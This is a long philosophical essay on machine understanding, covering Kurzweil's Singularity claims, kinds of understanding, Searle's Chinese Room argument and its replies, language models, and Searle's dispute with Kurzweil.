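# Whether machines understand, and whether the Singularity argument needs them to

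## Kurzweil's claim and the senses of "understand"

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more intelligent than people speed up technical progress so much that human life changes irreversibly. The mathematician John von Neumann reportedly spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human history. In 1965 I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines, which do the same in turn. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, later wrote of a "technological singularity". Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor known for his work on text and speech recognition, popularized the idea in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expects the Singularity around 2045.

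Kurzweil places the Singularity at the point where people can no longer follow what is going on. This leaves open whether the machines behind the progress understand anything themselves, and whether his argument needs them to. Both questions depend on what "understand" means, and the word covers several different achievements.

### What unenhanced people will fail to do

In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of the book, Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it permanently transforms human life. This definition does not mention comprehension, which he brings in with a question-and-answer essay, *A singularity q + a* (2005). There he says that nonbiological intelligence will first match human intelligence, then gain access to its own design and improve itself in ever shorter cycles, until progress is so fast that "unenhanced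 human intelligence will be unable to follow it". "Unenhanced" here means relying on the biological brain alone.

Kurzweil's verb is "follow", and in the chapter he mostly uses that or "keep up". He asks whether progress must reach a point at which humans cannot think fast enough to keep up, and answers, "For unenhanced humans, clearly so." Then he imagines 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent than today's and thinking 1,000 times faster. A calendar year would be like a millennium for them. With both factors at a million, an hour would bring a century of progress. Both figures come from the speed factor alone (a million hours is about 114 years). A person could therefore lose touch with such scientists even if she could understand each thing they found, much as someone who reads one paper a day loses touch with a field that publishes a thousand a day.

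Kurzweil treats the stronger claim more warily. "Some would say that we cannot comprehend it", he writes of the Singularity, and he grants that this is one reason for the name. He thinks looking past the event horizon is difficult but possible, because people can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life afterwards. In the essay he compares this to how physicists draw conclusions about black holes although nobody has been inside one. The claim he is answering concerns what people today can say in advance about a distant period, whereas the claim about following concerns people who are living through it.

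The word "unenhanced" matters as much as the verb. *The Six Epochs* includes a dialogue in which Molly, a woman from 2004, fears that George, a machine from 2048, will leave her in the dark because she "won't understand anyway". George replies that she will be able to grasp what he is up to if she really wants to, though this turns out to require enhancement. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their technology and become "vastly smarter", so the failure he predicts applies to those who decline enhancement. The dialogue also shows that he does not only use words about pace, since "understand" and "grasp" are about comprehension.

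Kurzweil has few doubts about what machines will be able to do. He expects computers to acquire human strengths, including the ability to build mental models of reality and run "what-if" experiments on them. He also expects machine intelligence to understand and master human emotion. But his definition of the Singularity includes none of this and covers only the speed of progress and the people who fall behind.

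In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the date of 2045 but now describes the Singularity itself as the merger, in which layers of virtual neurons in the cloud extend the brain and multiply its power millions of times. He says he chose the metaphor because it "captures our inability to comprehend such a radical shift" with present intelligence. In 2005 he had reported this inability as the opinion of some, but he now asserts it himself. He still allows an exemption, because he expects people to enhance their cognition fast enough to adapt. He also says that technology is already producing results beyond what people can understand "for some tasks", though he gives no example at that point. If he is right, a slower pace would not make those results understandable, because the speed at which they arrive is not the problem.

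### One chip, three kinds of understanding

A hypothetical case helps distinguish these claims. Suppose a design program produces a computer chip that passes every test and runs faster than any chip engineers have designed, but nobody can explain why it works.

An engineer may still read the design file easily. She knows the notation and can tell what each line specifies. This is linguistic understanding, which means knowing what words and sentences (or here, the symbols of a design language) mean. But she lacks explanatory understanding, which means grasping why something is so or how it works, well enough to answer new questions about it. She cannot say what would happen if the factory moved one wire, or why the designers of earlier chips never found this layout.

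Her team may work out completely how the chip works in two years. If the program has issued forty more designs by then, they understand the chip but have not kept up, because keeping up means following a development as fast as it happens. A colleague who tests each new chip on the day it arrives and records what it does keeps up with the series in a limited sense, but can't explain any of it. And an engineer who knows no Japanese may discover from measurements how a Japanese chip works, but still be unable to read its manual.

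Kurzweil's 2005 sentences best fit understanding in the sense of keeping up, and his 2024 remark about present technology fits explanatory understanding. The difference affects how much evidence each claim needs. People fall behind if designs arrive faster than anyone can study them, but they are unable to understand only if there are designs they could not understand however long they studied them.

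Explanatory understanding also comes in degrees, as Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, stresses in a paper on the logic of the notion. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round understands why the Earth orbits the Sun by the standard of a classroom, and fails by the standard of an astrophysics seminar. Wei also separates understanding why from merely knowing why. A child can learn from an adult that faulty wiring caused a fire, and have no idea how wiring does such a thing. In the notation of earlier work on which Wei builds, a person *i* knows why φ is the case when there is some explanation *t* such that *i* knows that *t* explains φ:

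∃t K*ᵢ*(t : φ)

Understanding why takes a further explanation, of how the first one does its explaining:

∃t₁ ∃t₂ K*ᵢ*(t₂ : (t₁ : φ))

An engineer satisfies the upper formula if she has learned that the chip owes its speed to an odd feedback loop, and the lower one if she can also say how the loop produces the speed. Wei's new system replaces this pair with an open-ended series of levels, from minimal understanding through everyday and scientific understanding to an ideal that nobody need reach. It also adds a symbol for "*i* understands why φ better than *j*". Some talk of machines surpassing people may amount to no more than this kind of comparison. The machine could be at a higher level than the engineer while she is still well above the lowest.

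### Who has the explanation

If no human can explain the chip, that shows only that people don't understand it, not that the machine contains the explanation. For any one design, there are four possibilities.

| Who understands why the chip works | What that would look like |
|---|---|
| The machine only | The program answers new questions about the chip correctly, for reasons that no engineer can take in. |
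| Humans only | The program hit on the layout by blind trial, and engineers later worked out the physics. |
| Both | The program has a usable account of the chip, and engineers reach one too, perhaps years later. |
| Neither | Trial and error produced a chip that works, and no account of it exists anywhere. |

If people cannot explain the chip, the remaining possibilities are "the machine only" and "neither". Concluding that the machine understands it requires another premise, that nothing so good could come about unless somebody or something understood how it works. Kurzweil's own history of the universe makes that premise hard to defend, because he puts biological evolution and technology on one accelerating curve, and evolution produced the human brain before anyone existed who could understand brains. If people merely fail to keep up, even less follows, because they may find the explanation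 later, so "both" also remains possible.

The table works only if people can tell the human from the machine. Kurzweil thinks they won't be able to after the Singularity, so the four cases apply only to unenhanced people and to the period before any merger.

### Symbols, meaning and experience

The present debate centres on large language models, which are neural networks that engineers train to predict text and usually train further on feedback and tasks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how they work. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token receives a number, which the model turns into a vector, a long list of values that can encode possible meanings. The model's layers then adjust each vector based on the others. The vector for "bat" may begin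 with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose those of the animal if "baseball" appeared earlier. Finally, the model gives a probability for every token that might come next. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of parameters until these predictions are good. Engineers know each step exactly, but they cannot tell from the parameters how a model arrives at a particular answer.

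Philosophers use the terms syntax and semantics to discuss whether such a system deals in meanings at all. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what the symbols mean. The most sceptical view reported in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* is that computers can never understand, because they manipulate symbols by following instructions and cannot interpret them. The best-known argument for that view is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book.

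Meaning is a special case of what philosophers call intentionality, the property of being about something. The term has no special connection to intending. When the engineer thinks that a transistor is overheating, her thought is about the transistor. One of the oldest questions in the dispute is whether a pattern of numbers in a computer can be about a transistor in its own right, or only because people read it that way.

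Functionalism gives one reason to think that a machine can understand. It defines a mental state by what the state does in a system, whatever the system is made of. The belief that it is raining, for example, is roughly the state that rain causes and that leads its owner to take an umbrella. If functionalism is right, being made of silicon does not in itself prevent a machine from having mental states. Kurzweil's forecast that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological" is consistent with functionalism, and someone who thinks that a mind depends on the biology of the brain has reason to reject both.

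Consciousness, meaning having experiences, is different from understanding, though people often confuse the two. A student may feel strongly that they have understood a proof and then fail the first question about it, so understanding cannot consist in that feeling. People still disagree about whether understanding requires some experience. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says that current models have substantial "functional understanding" in bounded domains, including the ability to generalise and to reason in several steps, but lack what would support a human-like, experiential understanding. A sceptic may reply that functional understanding is not really understanding.

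### A framework for claims about machines

In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues, a group of four from philosophy, psychology, cognitive science and computer science, try to make such disagreements tractable. They ask that every claim take the form "S understands T", with the system S and the target T specified, but they don't defend one account of understanding. S might be language models as a class, one trained model, a model with access to tools, or a model and a person working as a unit. T might be English syntax, falling bodies, or a patient. Freeborn, in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), similarly separates the question of whether language models understand language from the further question of whether that gives them an understanding of the world. For the chip, T is how the circuits work, and fluent English about circuits would not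 settle whether a system understands that.

To show why the word "understands" needs the same care, Chen and colleagues compare two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past observations. EQUATION calculates d = ½gt², where *d* is the distance, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *t* the time. On a test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. One scientist concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Another prefers EQUATION because it contains the relation between time and distance that the table leaves implicit. The scientists agree about every fact, so their disagreement is over whether a good score *is* understanding or is merely evidence of it.

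People who hold an ability-based account think understanding consists in performance. They don't have to say that LOOK-UP understands, because they can count performance on new cases. LOOK-UP fails when asked for a time that is missing from the table, while EQUATION succeeds. But it is hard for them to say how much ability a finite set of tests establishes, since scores can mislead. *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?* recalls the case of Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary body language.

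A model-based account places understanding inside the system, in its representations or procedures, and so immediately favours EQUATION. Its defenders have to say which internal properties count and how anyone could detect them. They also have to explain the case of a person whose brain encodes Newton's law but who keeps misapplying it, since an inner model that has no effect on behaviour seems insufficient for understanding. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) use case studies from the philosophy of science to question whether an inner model that tracks objects and predicts events amounts to human-like understanding.

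Chen and colleagues add two requirements that can be attached to either account. The etiological requirement is that the model or ability must have come about through the right contact with the target. They imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. Sessions with another woman of the same name, alike in all relevant respects, would have left the program in exactly the same state. If it still seems that the program understands only the Alex it has dealt with, then understanding depends partly on history. The phenomenological requirement concerns experience. A mother who says that her 13-year-old does not know what love is means that the girl has not experienced it.

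Mixed accounts are also possible. One family of them ties understanding to compression. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) explains the link by saying that to understand a domain is to have a mental model of its structure that allows prediction, and that we don't need to store what we can predict. For example, EQUATION produces with one line the answers that LOOK-UP has to store in a table.

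Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue against the view that all this is idle so long as the outputs are good. Their example is a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling case. She can't tell from a 95% benchmark score whether to believe this particular diagnosis. She could look at how the model did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what the disease is, which is what she wants to find out. So she has to ask what produced the answer: whether the model is sensitive to causes, whether it would still succeed if the details changed, and whether its statements about the disease fit together. Philosophers have proposed each of these as the mark of understanding. An engineer deciding whether to put the unexplained chip into an aircraft faces much the same problem. The argument shows that people need to tell sound processes from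 lucky ones. But someone who thinks understanding also requires intentionality or experience could accept all of it and still deny that the model understands the disease.

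## Searle's Chinese Room argument and the replies to it

John Searle (1932–2025) devised the Chinese Room to show that a computer could pass every test of language without understanding the language. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself doing a computer's work by hand in a language he could not read.

### The man in the room

Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories, including questions the stories didn't explicitly answer. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, a human reader will say no. If the story instead says that he was very pleased with the hamburger and left a large tip, the reader will say yes. Schank's programs could give the same answers because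 they contained a "script", a representation of what people ordinarily know about restaurants.

Searle attacked "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands a story, and that the program explains how people understand it. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

To test this view, he supposes that he is locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and isn't sure he could tell it from Japanese, or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by shape alone. They then give him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which Chinese shapes to pass back out. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, or that they call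 what he sends back answers and the English rules the program.

They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any native speaker would. After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. Yet he doesn't even know that the Chinese story has a hamburger in it. He has done everything that Schank's computer does, and Searle concludes that if doing this doesn't make him understand Chinese, it doesn't make the computer understand it either.

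Searle includes the English stories for comparison. The man answers equally well in both languages but understands only English, so understanding cannot consist in giving good answers. Searle also responds to the objection that understanding comes in degrees. He agrees that it does, since he understands English better than French and French better than German. But he doesn't understand Chinese at all, and he says the same of the computer.

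### The general argument

Searle later put the argument in a general form. In the version of 1984, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports it, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax alone neither amounts to semantics nor is enough to produce it.
4. Therefore, programs alone neither amount to minds nor are enough to produce them.

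It follows from Searle's premises that a program is not enough for a mind. If it were, it would also be enough for mental contents, because minds have them. But a program is only syntax, and syntax is not enough for contents. Few critics dispute that human minds have contents, and some deny that a running program is purely formal. The argument depends mostly on the claim that syntax is not enough for semantics, which Searle supports with the example of the room, where the man has all the syntax but none of the semantics.

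### Something other than the man

Defenders of the systems reply, including Kurzweil, accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese. They say that the whole system does, and that he is only one part of it, along with the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. If they are right, the room is no evidence that syntax is insufficient for semantics, because Searle looked for semantics in the man alone.

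An earlier example makes this seem less strange. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions for a person to carry out by hand. The person doesn't need to know how to play chess, or even that the symbols represent moves. An opponent who saw only the moves would still think something in the room was playing chess.

Searle answers the systems reply by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle argues that the system therefore doesn't understand it either, because the system is just a part of him.

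That last step does not follow, because a part of a person can do things that the person can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from the philosopher Jack Copeland, that modules in our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls. Most people who catch one could not solve such an equation. Searle foresaw the suggestion that the man might contain two subsystems, one for each language. He objected that they would be nothing alike, since the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers and the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But the dispute is about whether the Chinese subsystem knows more than that.

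Searle has a better point when he says that his opponents beg the question as well. Their only reason to believe that the system understands Chinese is that it gives the right answers, and he designed the example to test whether right answers are enough. He adds that at some level of description a stomach also processes information and runs a program, so his opponents need a principle that explains why stomachs don't understand anything. The version in which the man memorises the rule book doesn't show that the system lacks understanding, but the systems reply alone gives no reason to think that it understands.

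According to the virtual-mind reply, the running program creates a further agent, and this agent understands Chinese, not the man or the room. Similarly, a games console can run a character who speaks Chinese although the console itself speaks no language. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky suggested something like this in 1980, and the philosopher David Cole later developed it by asking what an unrestricted conversation with the room would be like. If people outside asked in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would not give Searle's height or his breakfast, and his memories and opinions would play no part in producing them. Cole also imagines a program that answers in both Chinese and Korean, where each speaker claims not to know the other's language. The two speakers could not be one mind, so they could not both be the mind of the man who runs the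 program.

Searle's remarks about subsystems come closest to answering this. The physicist Roger Penrose, who sides with Searle here, finds it implausible that a person carrying out a procedure could create a disembodied understanding without any effect on that person's own consciousness. Cole's cases do show that if the program creates an understanding of Chinese, that understanding belongs to someone other than Searle, and his own ignorance of Chinese doesn't count against it. They don't show that this other someone exists, since a character in a novel also has a height and opinions, and nobody thinks she understands anything.

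### A robot and a simulated brain

Defenders of the robot reply accept that syntax alone is not enough for understanding. They argue that most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one. If engineers put the computer into a robot with a camera and arms, its symbols might similarly get their meaning from causal connections with the things around it. Searle's conclusion would then be true of programs alone, but would not apply to a program in a robot.

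Searle first points out that anyone who needs the robot has conceded that cognition is more than handling formal symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and just has more symbols to process that mean nothing to him.

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who helped develop the computational theory of mind, replied that Searle had shown only that a little man in the head is the wrong kind of causal connection between symbols and the world, not that every kind is wrong. Searle also assumes that a connection with the world can give symbols meaning only if the man who handles them is aware of it. Many philosophers of language would deny this, because they think a symbol can refer to hamburgers by virtue of what regularly causes it, regardless of what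 the person handling it knows. Searle's answer therefore works only for those who already share his view of meaning, and how symbols come to be about things (the symbol grounding problem) is itself disputed.

The brain-simulator reply challenges the claim that syntax is not enough for understanding. Suppose the program has no information about restaurants, but reproduces every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story about a restaurant. If the speaker understands the story, it is hard to say what the program could lack.

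Searle changes the example so that the man, instead of working with paper, opens and closes valves in a huge network of water pipes. Each connection corresponds to a synapse, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. The man does not understand Chinese, and Searle finds it absurd to say that he and the pipes together do. In his view, the simulation copies only the pattern of neuron firings and leaves out what matters about the brain, its power to produce intentional states.

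The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pipes are weaker evidence than the original room. Searle could say from his own experience that he understood nothing in the room, but no one can make such a report about the pipes, so that example depends on the feeling that waterworks don't understand. The philosopher Leibniz relied on the same feeling when he imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, in which a visitor would find only parts pushing one another. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would see only chemicals passing between cells, so if the feeling were reliable, it would show that brains don't understand either.

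Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, raised another difficulty in 1980. He imagined replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. If Searle is right, Pylyshyn wrote, the person would go on speaking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Searle could accept this and leave neuroscientists to find out when it happens. That would be consistent, but he would have to believe that a person can lose all understanding without anyone else being able to notice, and perhaps without noticing it themselves.

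### The luminous room

Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who work closely with neuroscience, replied to Searle in *Scientific American* in 1990. They agreed that the room does not understand Chinese, but denied that the example shows syntax could never be enough. In their view, the brain is a network that transforms vectors, and the room uses the wrong kind of computation.

Paul and Patricia Churchland imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and moving a magnet produces such waves. But the room stays dark, so the person concludes that Maxwell was wrong. The magnet is actually moving too slowly, since visible light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second and an arm can manage only a few. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that Searle makes a similar mistake by slowing the computation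 down so far that people no longer recognise it as understanding.

Speed may not matter as much as Pinker suggests. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of Searle's most persistent critics, held that a creature too slow to cope with its surroundings is not intelligent in practice. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed that slowness rules out thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if we met extraterrestrials who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, their speed would show nothing about whether we understand our own languages. The luminous room makes a good case even without the point about speed, because when an example is so far from ordinary experience, our failure to see any understanding in it is poor evidence that there is none. However, the comparison does not make it likely that computation produces understanding, since physicists had independent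 evidence for Maxwell's theory and nobody has evidence of that quality for strong AI.

Searle's 1980 paper also contains a reason to reject the comparison with electromagnetic waves. The waves have physical effects at any frequency, but he says formal properties by themselves can cause only the next stage of the program.

### Recipes and cakes

This last claim depends on the premise that programs are purely formal, which several critics dispute. Dennett remarks that a program lying on a shelf cannot even add. A computer running the program is a physical machine whose states cause other states, and it is unclear why anyone should call that "syntax alone". David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, makes the point with a parody of Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

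Searle can reply that a recipe specifies flour and butter, whereas a program can run on almost anything. His examples include water pipes and a computer made of toilet paper and small stones. A program leaves out something essential if understanding depends on materials, as crumbliness does, but it may leave out nothing if understanding depends on organisation. Searle points out that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave them drenched, but rain is a clear case where the material matters. A functionalist would say that understanding is more like playing chess, and it is hard to name anything that a simulated game of chess lacks.

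In the 1990s Searle further argued that computation is observer-relative, meaning that a thing computes only because someone interprets it that way. He said that even a wall could count as running a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matches the program. If so, computation could not explain minds, because whether someone has a mind does not depend on anybody's interpretation. Chalmers and the philosopher Ned Block reply that a computer has to do more than match a pattern. If the input had been different, a computer would have gone into the state that the program specifies for that input, and a wall would not. That seems enough to show that walls are not computers, but it leaves open whether the states of a real computer mean anything.

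### Evidence from behaviour

According to the other-minds reply, we judge whether other people understand Chinese by their behaviour, so we should credit a computer with understanding if it behaves just as well. The roboticist Hans Moravec supports a version of this reply. Its defenders accuse Searle of applying a stricter standard to machines than to people, but they do not target any particular premise of his argument.

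Searle's answer to the other minds reply is short. He says the question is what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we find out that they do. Searle is right to draw this distinction, which also divided the two scientists over the falling-object programs. But the reply can be put as a point about evidence, and his answer doesn't fully address that version. If fluent behaviour is good evidence of understanding in people, he has to explain why it isn't good evidence in machines.

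Searle agrees that we would find it irresistible to attribute intentionality to a robot that behaved just like a person, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He thinks we would stop once we learned that it was running a formal program. We have no such reason to stop with apes and dogs, and we can also see that they are made of much the same stuff as we are. But learning about the program should change our minds about the robot only if programs can't produce understanding, which the Chinese Room was supposed to show. Someone who found that argument unconvincing has no reason to discount the robot's behaviour.

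### What Searle allows

Searle says that a machine can obviously think, because people are machines that think, though he is often taken to have argued that no machine could. He says that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too, and that one with quite different chemistry might. Whether it would is an empirical question, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. He even allows that a digital computer can think, in the thin sense that a brain counts as one because it can be described as running a program. He denies only that anything could understand *solely* because it runs the right program.

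On Searle's view, an artificial device could understand if it had the relevant causal powers of the brain. He does not say which powers these are, so his alternative is hard to assess. Pinker suggests that what matters is the pattern of connections between brain cells, which carries out the right information processing. If so, a suitably organised computer might also have the relevant powers. Searle would reject this, but the Chinese Room cannot show which properties of neurons matter.

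The argument also places no limit on what machines can do. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so he must accept that a computer could perform at any level without understanding anything. For the same reason, no improvement in a computer's performance could refute him.

### What philosophers say when asked

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked academic philosophers whether the Chinese Room understands. About two thirds of those who answered said it does not, and somewhat under a fifth said it does.

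This is good evidence that the systems reply has not persuaded most philosophers, but it doesn't show that most accept Searle's conclusion. The Churchlands and anyone who accepts the robot reply would also have to say that the room doesn't understand, yet they think Searle is wrong about what artificial systems could do. The survey's short question also doesn't specify whether "the room" means the man, the whole system or a virtual mind. Agreement among philosophers is also weaker evidence than agreement among engineers about a bridge, because there is no independent check on how often philosophers are right about such cases. Finally, the respondents answered two years before chatbots based on large language models became widely known.

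### Rules that nobody wrote

In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese Room because he thought a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker was so far off that it was science fiction. That objection is no longer convincing. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, notes that some people believe language models have passed Turing's test, and that some of these people still deny, as Searle would, that the models are intelligent.

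Schank's group wrote its scripts by hand, whereas nobody wrote the rules that a language model's trained network follows. This difference might matter to Searle's argument. In 1991 the philosopher Andy Clark argued that Searle was right about Schank's programs but wrong about neural networks, because networks have the kind of flexible, fine-grained structure that matters in brains.

The author Robert Wright thinks that trained networks defeat the argument. In a 2026 conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he compares training to evolution, because training keeps the changes to the network's connections that improve its predictions. It does better than random mutation because a technique called backpropagation is used to identify which changes are likely to help. The words start as "gibberish symbols" to the network, and nobody tells it what they mean. But Wright says that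 once the network predicts them well, its mathematics contains a representation of their meanings.

Wright makes the case against Searle in more detail in an earlier essay, Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*. It starts with a toy map that plots animals by deadliness and speed. A rattlesnake is at (8, 3), a scorpion at (5, 2) and a tiger at (10, 10). The rattlesnake is about 3.2 units from the scorpion and 7.3 from the tiger, so on these two measures it is more like the scorpion. A language model's vectors amount to such a map in thousands of dimensions, on which words with similar meanings tend to lie close together. Wright takes this to be a kind of semantics, which Searle had said computers lack. Newer models also process images, so they can identify an apple when someone points a phone at it. This is Wright's answer to anyone who objects that such a map relates words only to other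 words.

Mind Matters (2024) replied to Wright that the basic mechanism behind language models is not new. This reply misses the point, because an old mechanism could still produce semantics. The difficulty for Wright is that Searle's premises don't concern who wrote the program. In 1980 Searle allowed for "any formal program you like", and running a trained network consists of arithmetic that a person could do by hand without learning any Chinese. A network with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion operations for each token, so a person doing one operation a second would need more than 6,000 years per token.

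Wright also says that the rule books in Searle's room contain no mapping of symbols onto meaning. This is not quite fair to the programs Searle was discussing, because Schank's scripts did represent how ordering, eating and paying are related. The man in the room had that script in his first batch of papers, but he saw only squiggles. A table of coordinates would be no more use to him. Images reach the network as numbers, just as the camera's output reached the man inside the robot. Searle's answer to the robot reply therefore applies to Wright's apple too, with the same force as before.

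So if the argument works at all, it works against trained networks. But these networks could strengthen the systems reply. Searle complained that its defenders' only evidence was correct output. If researchers can find structures inside a network that track what words mean, and can show that the network uses them to produce its answers, the defenders will have a second kind of evidence. That still wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness. Searle's 1980 paper mentions consciousness in a passing remark about what other kinds of chemistry might produce, although Nonzero's essay claims it never does. The paper's argument doesn't depend on consciousness. By 2010, though, Searle was describing his conclusion as about "consciousness or intentionality", and Chalmers thinks consciousness had been the real issue all along.

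Asking a model whether it understands does not show whether it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT first said that it understood English words, then agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. A model trained on both ordinary conversation and essays about Searle could easily produce either answer, whether or not it understood anything.

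A more formal attempt to refute Searle comes from Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, who starts with what the rule book must contain. People outside the room could ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, and a finite book can't list all the answers. It must therefore contain a method of multiplication that works for cases nobody wrote down. To measure this, Choi defines the "intelligence density" of a system *S* as

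I(*S*) = log N(*S*) / C(*S*)

where N(*S*) is the number of independent outputs that the system can produce and C(*S*) is the length of its complete description. Outputs are independent if neither helps to predict the other. A table of the 100 products of single digits, at about 7 bits each, takes up 700 bits and has a density of about 0.01. As the table grows, its density falls towards zero. A multiplication algorithm keeps the same length however many products it can generate, so its density rises without limit, and Choi says that such a system "knows" its domain. For a neural network, C is the total size of the weights, which training fixes. A network could therefore know a domain in this sense even though nobody wrote its rules.

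Choi then defines meaning, within a domain, as a selection and ordering of functions that produces correct outputs. Under that definition, the right syntax is enough for semantics wherever someone can specify what counts as correct, so Searle's key premise is false in those domains. But Searle never supposed that the rule book was a mere list, so the proof that it must contain algorithms does not affect his argument. He would also reject the definition. He says that a computer which types "4" when asked for two plus two has no idea that "4" means 4, and a better algorithm for addition would not change his mind. Choi leaves the origin of intentionality to a separate treatment of understanding, although intentionality is what Searle thought the computer lacked. Choi's result is also limited to domains where correctness can be specified. Arithmetic is one, but much of a conversation in Chinese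 would be about things like breakfast or someone's opinion of Mao, and no rule determines which answers to those questions are correct.

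## The dispute between Searle and Kurzweil

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that machines would become conscious, which is what he meant by "spiritual". He also predicted that within a few decades people would have their brains scanned, run the resulting programs on better hardware and keep backup copies in case of accidents. Searle reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in April 1999, under the title "I Married a Computer". He assumed for the sake of argument that computers would do everything Kurzweil said they would, and argued that this had no bearing on whether they would be conscious or understand anything. The two men returned to the question several times over the next thirteen years.

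### The Chess Room

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Kurzweil had predicted to within a year when a machine would do this, and he cited this as a reason to trust his other predictions.

Searle's review explains how Deep Blue chose its moves. The program could examine 200 million positions a second and usually looked twelve moves ahead, counting White's and Black's moves separately. Searle's illustration assumes eight possible moves at each turn, which gives about 69 billion positions. Deep Blue could examine that many in just under six minutes. A scoring function then scored each final position on about 8,000 factors, such as lost pieces and mobility. The program worked backwards from these scores and picked the move that led to the highest one.

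Searle then adapts the Chinese Room. A man who can't play chess receives symbols that, unknown to him, stand for positions on a board. He uses a book to look up which symbols to send back, and if the book is good enough, he wins. People outside think he is a strong player, but he understands nothing about chess. Searle says the same of Deep Blue, whose symbols could just as well have stood for baseball plays or dance steps.

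Chess is a harder case for Searle than Chinese. The Chinese word for "hamburger" refers to something outside the room, which the man has never connected with the symbol. But a bishop is hardly anything beyond its role in the game, so it is less clear what a system that handles this role perfectly is missing. Deep Blue's symbols could stand for dance steps, as Searle suggests, only if the dance had exactly the structure of chess, and then the dancers would in effect be playing chess. Searle can still say that Kasparov was consciously studying a board and planning his strategy, and that nothing like this happened inside Deep Blue. This is plausible, but it is a claim about consciousness, and the Chinese room argument does little to support it.

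### Two senses of "intelligent"

Searle thinks Kurzweil's deepest mistake concerns the word "intelligence". He calls mass, molecules and mountains observer-independent, or intrinsic, because they exist whatever anyone thinks about them. Money, marriage and football games are observer-relative, because they exist only if people have certain attitudes.

"Intelligence" can be intrinsic or observer-relative. Searle is intrinsically more intelligent than his dog because he has mental processes that the dog lacks and can use them to solve problems. A pocket calculator is more intelligent than Searle at arithmetic only in the observer-relative sense, because people designed it to produce answers useful to them and it has no mental life. So when Kurzweil says that machines will exceed human intelligence, Searle can agree in the observer-relative sense while seeing no evidence for it in the intrinsic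 sense. He calls the distinction "fatal to Kurzweil's entire argument" and used it again in 2014 against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence.

Searle's distinction exposes a gap in Kurzweil's reasoning, since a machine that solves more problems than people do need not have a mind. But Searle's two senses leave out behavioural intelligence, which is measured only by what a system does and can be observer-independent without being mental. Calling an autopilot intelligent may be a metaphor, but its ability to land a plane safely, unlike the status of a piece of paper as money, does not depend on what people believe about it. The distinction therefore damages Kurzweil's claims about machine minds much more than his claims about what machines will achieve.

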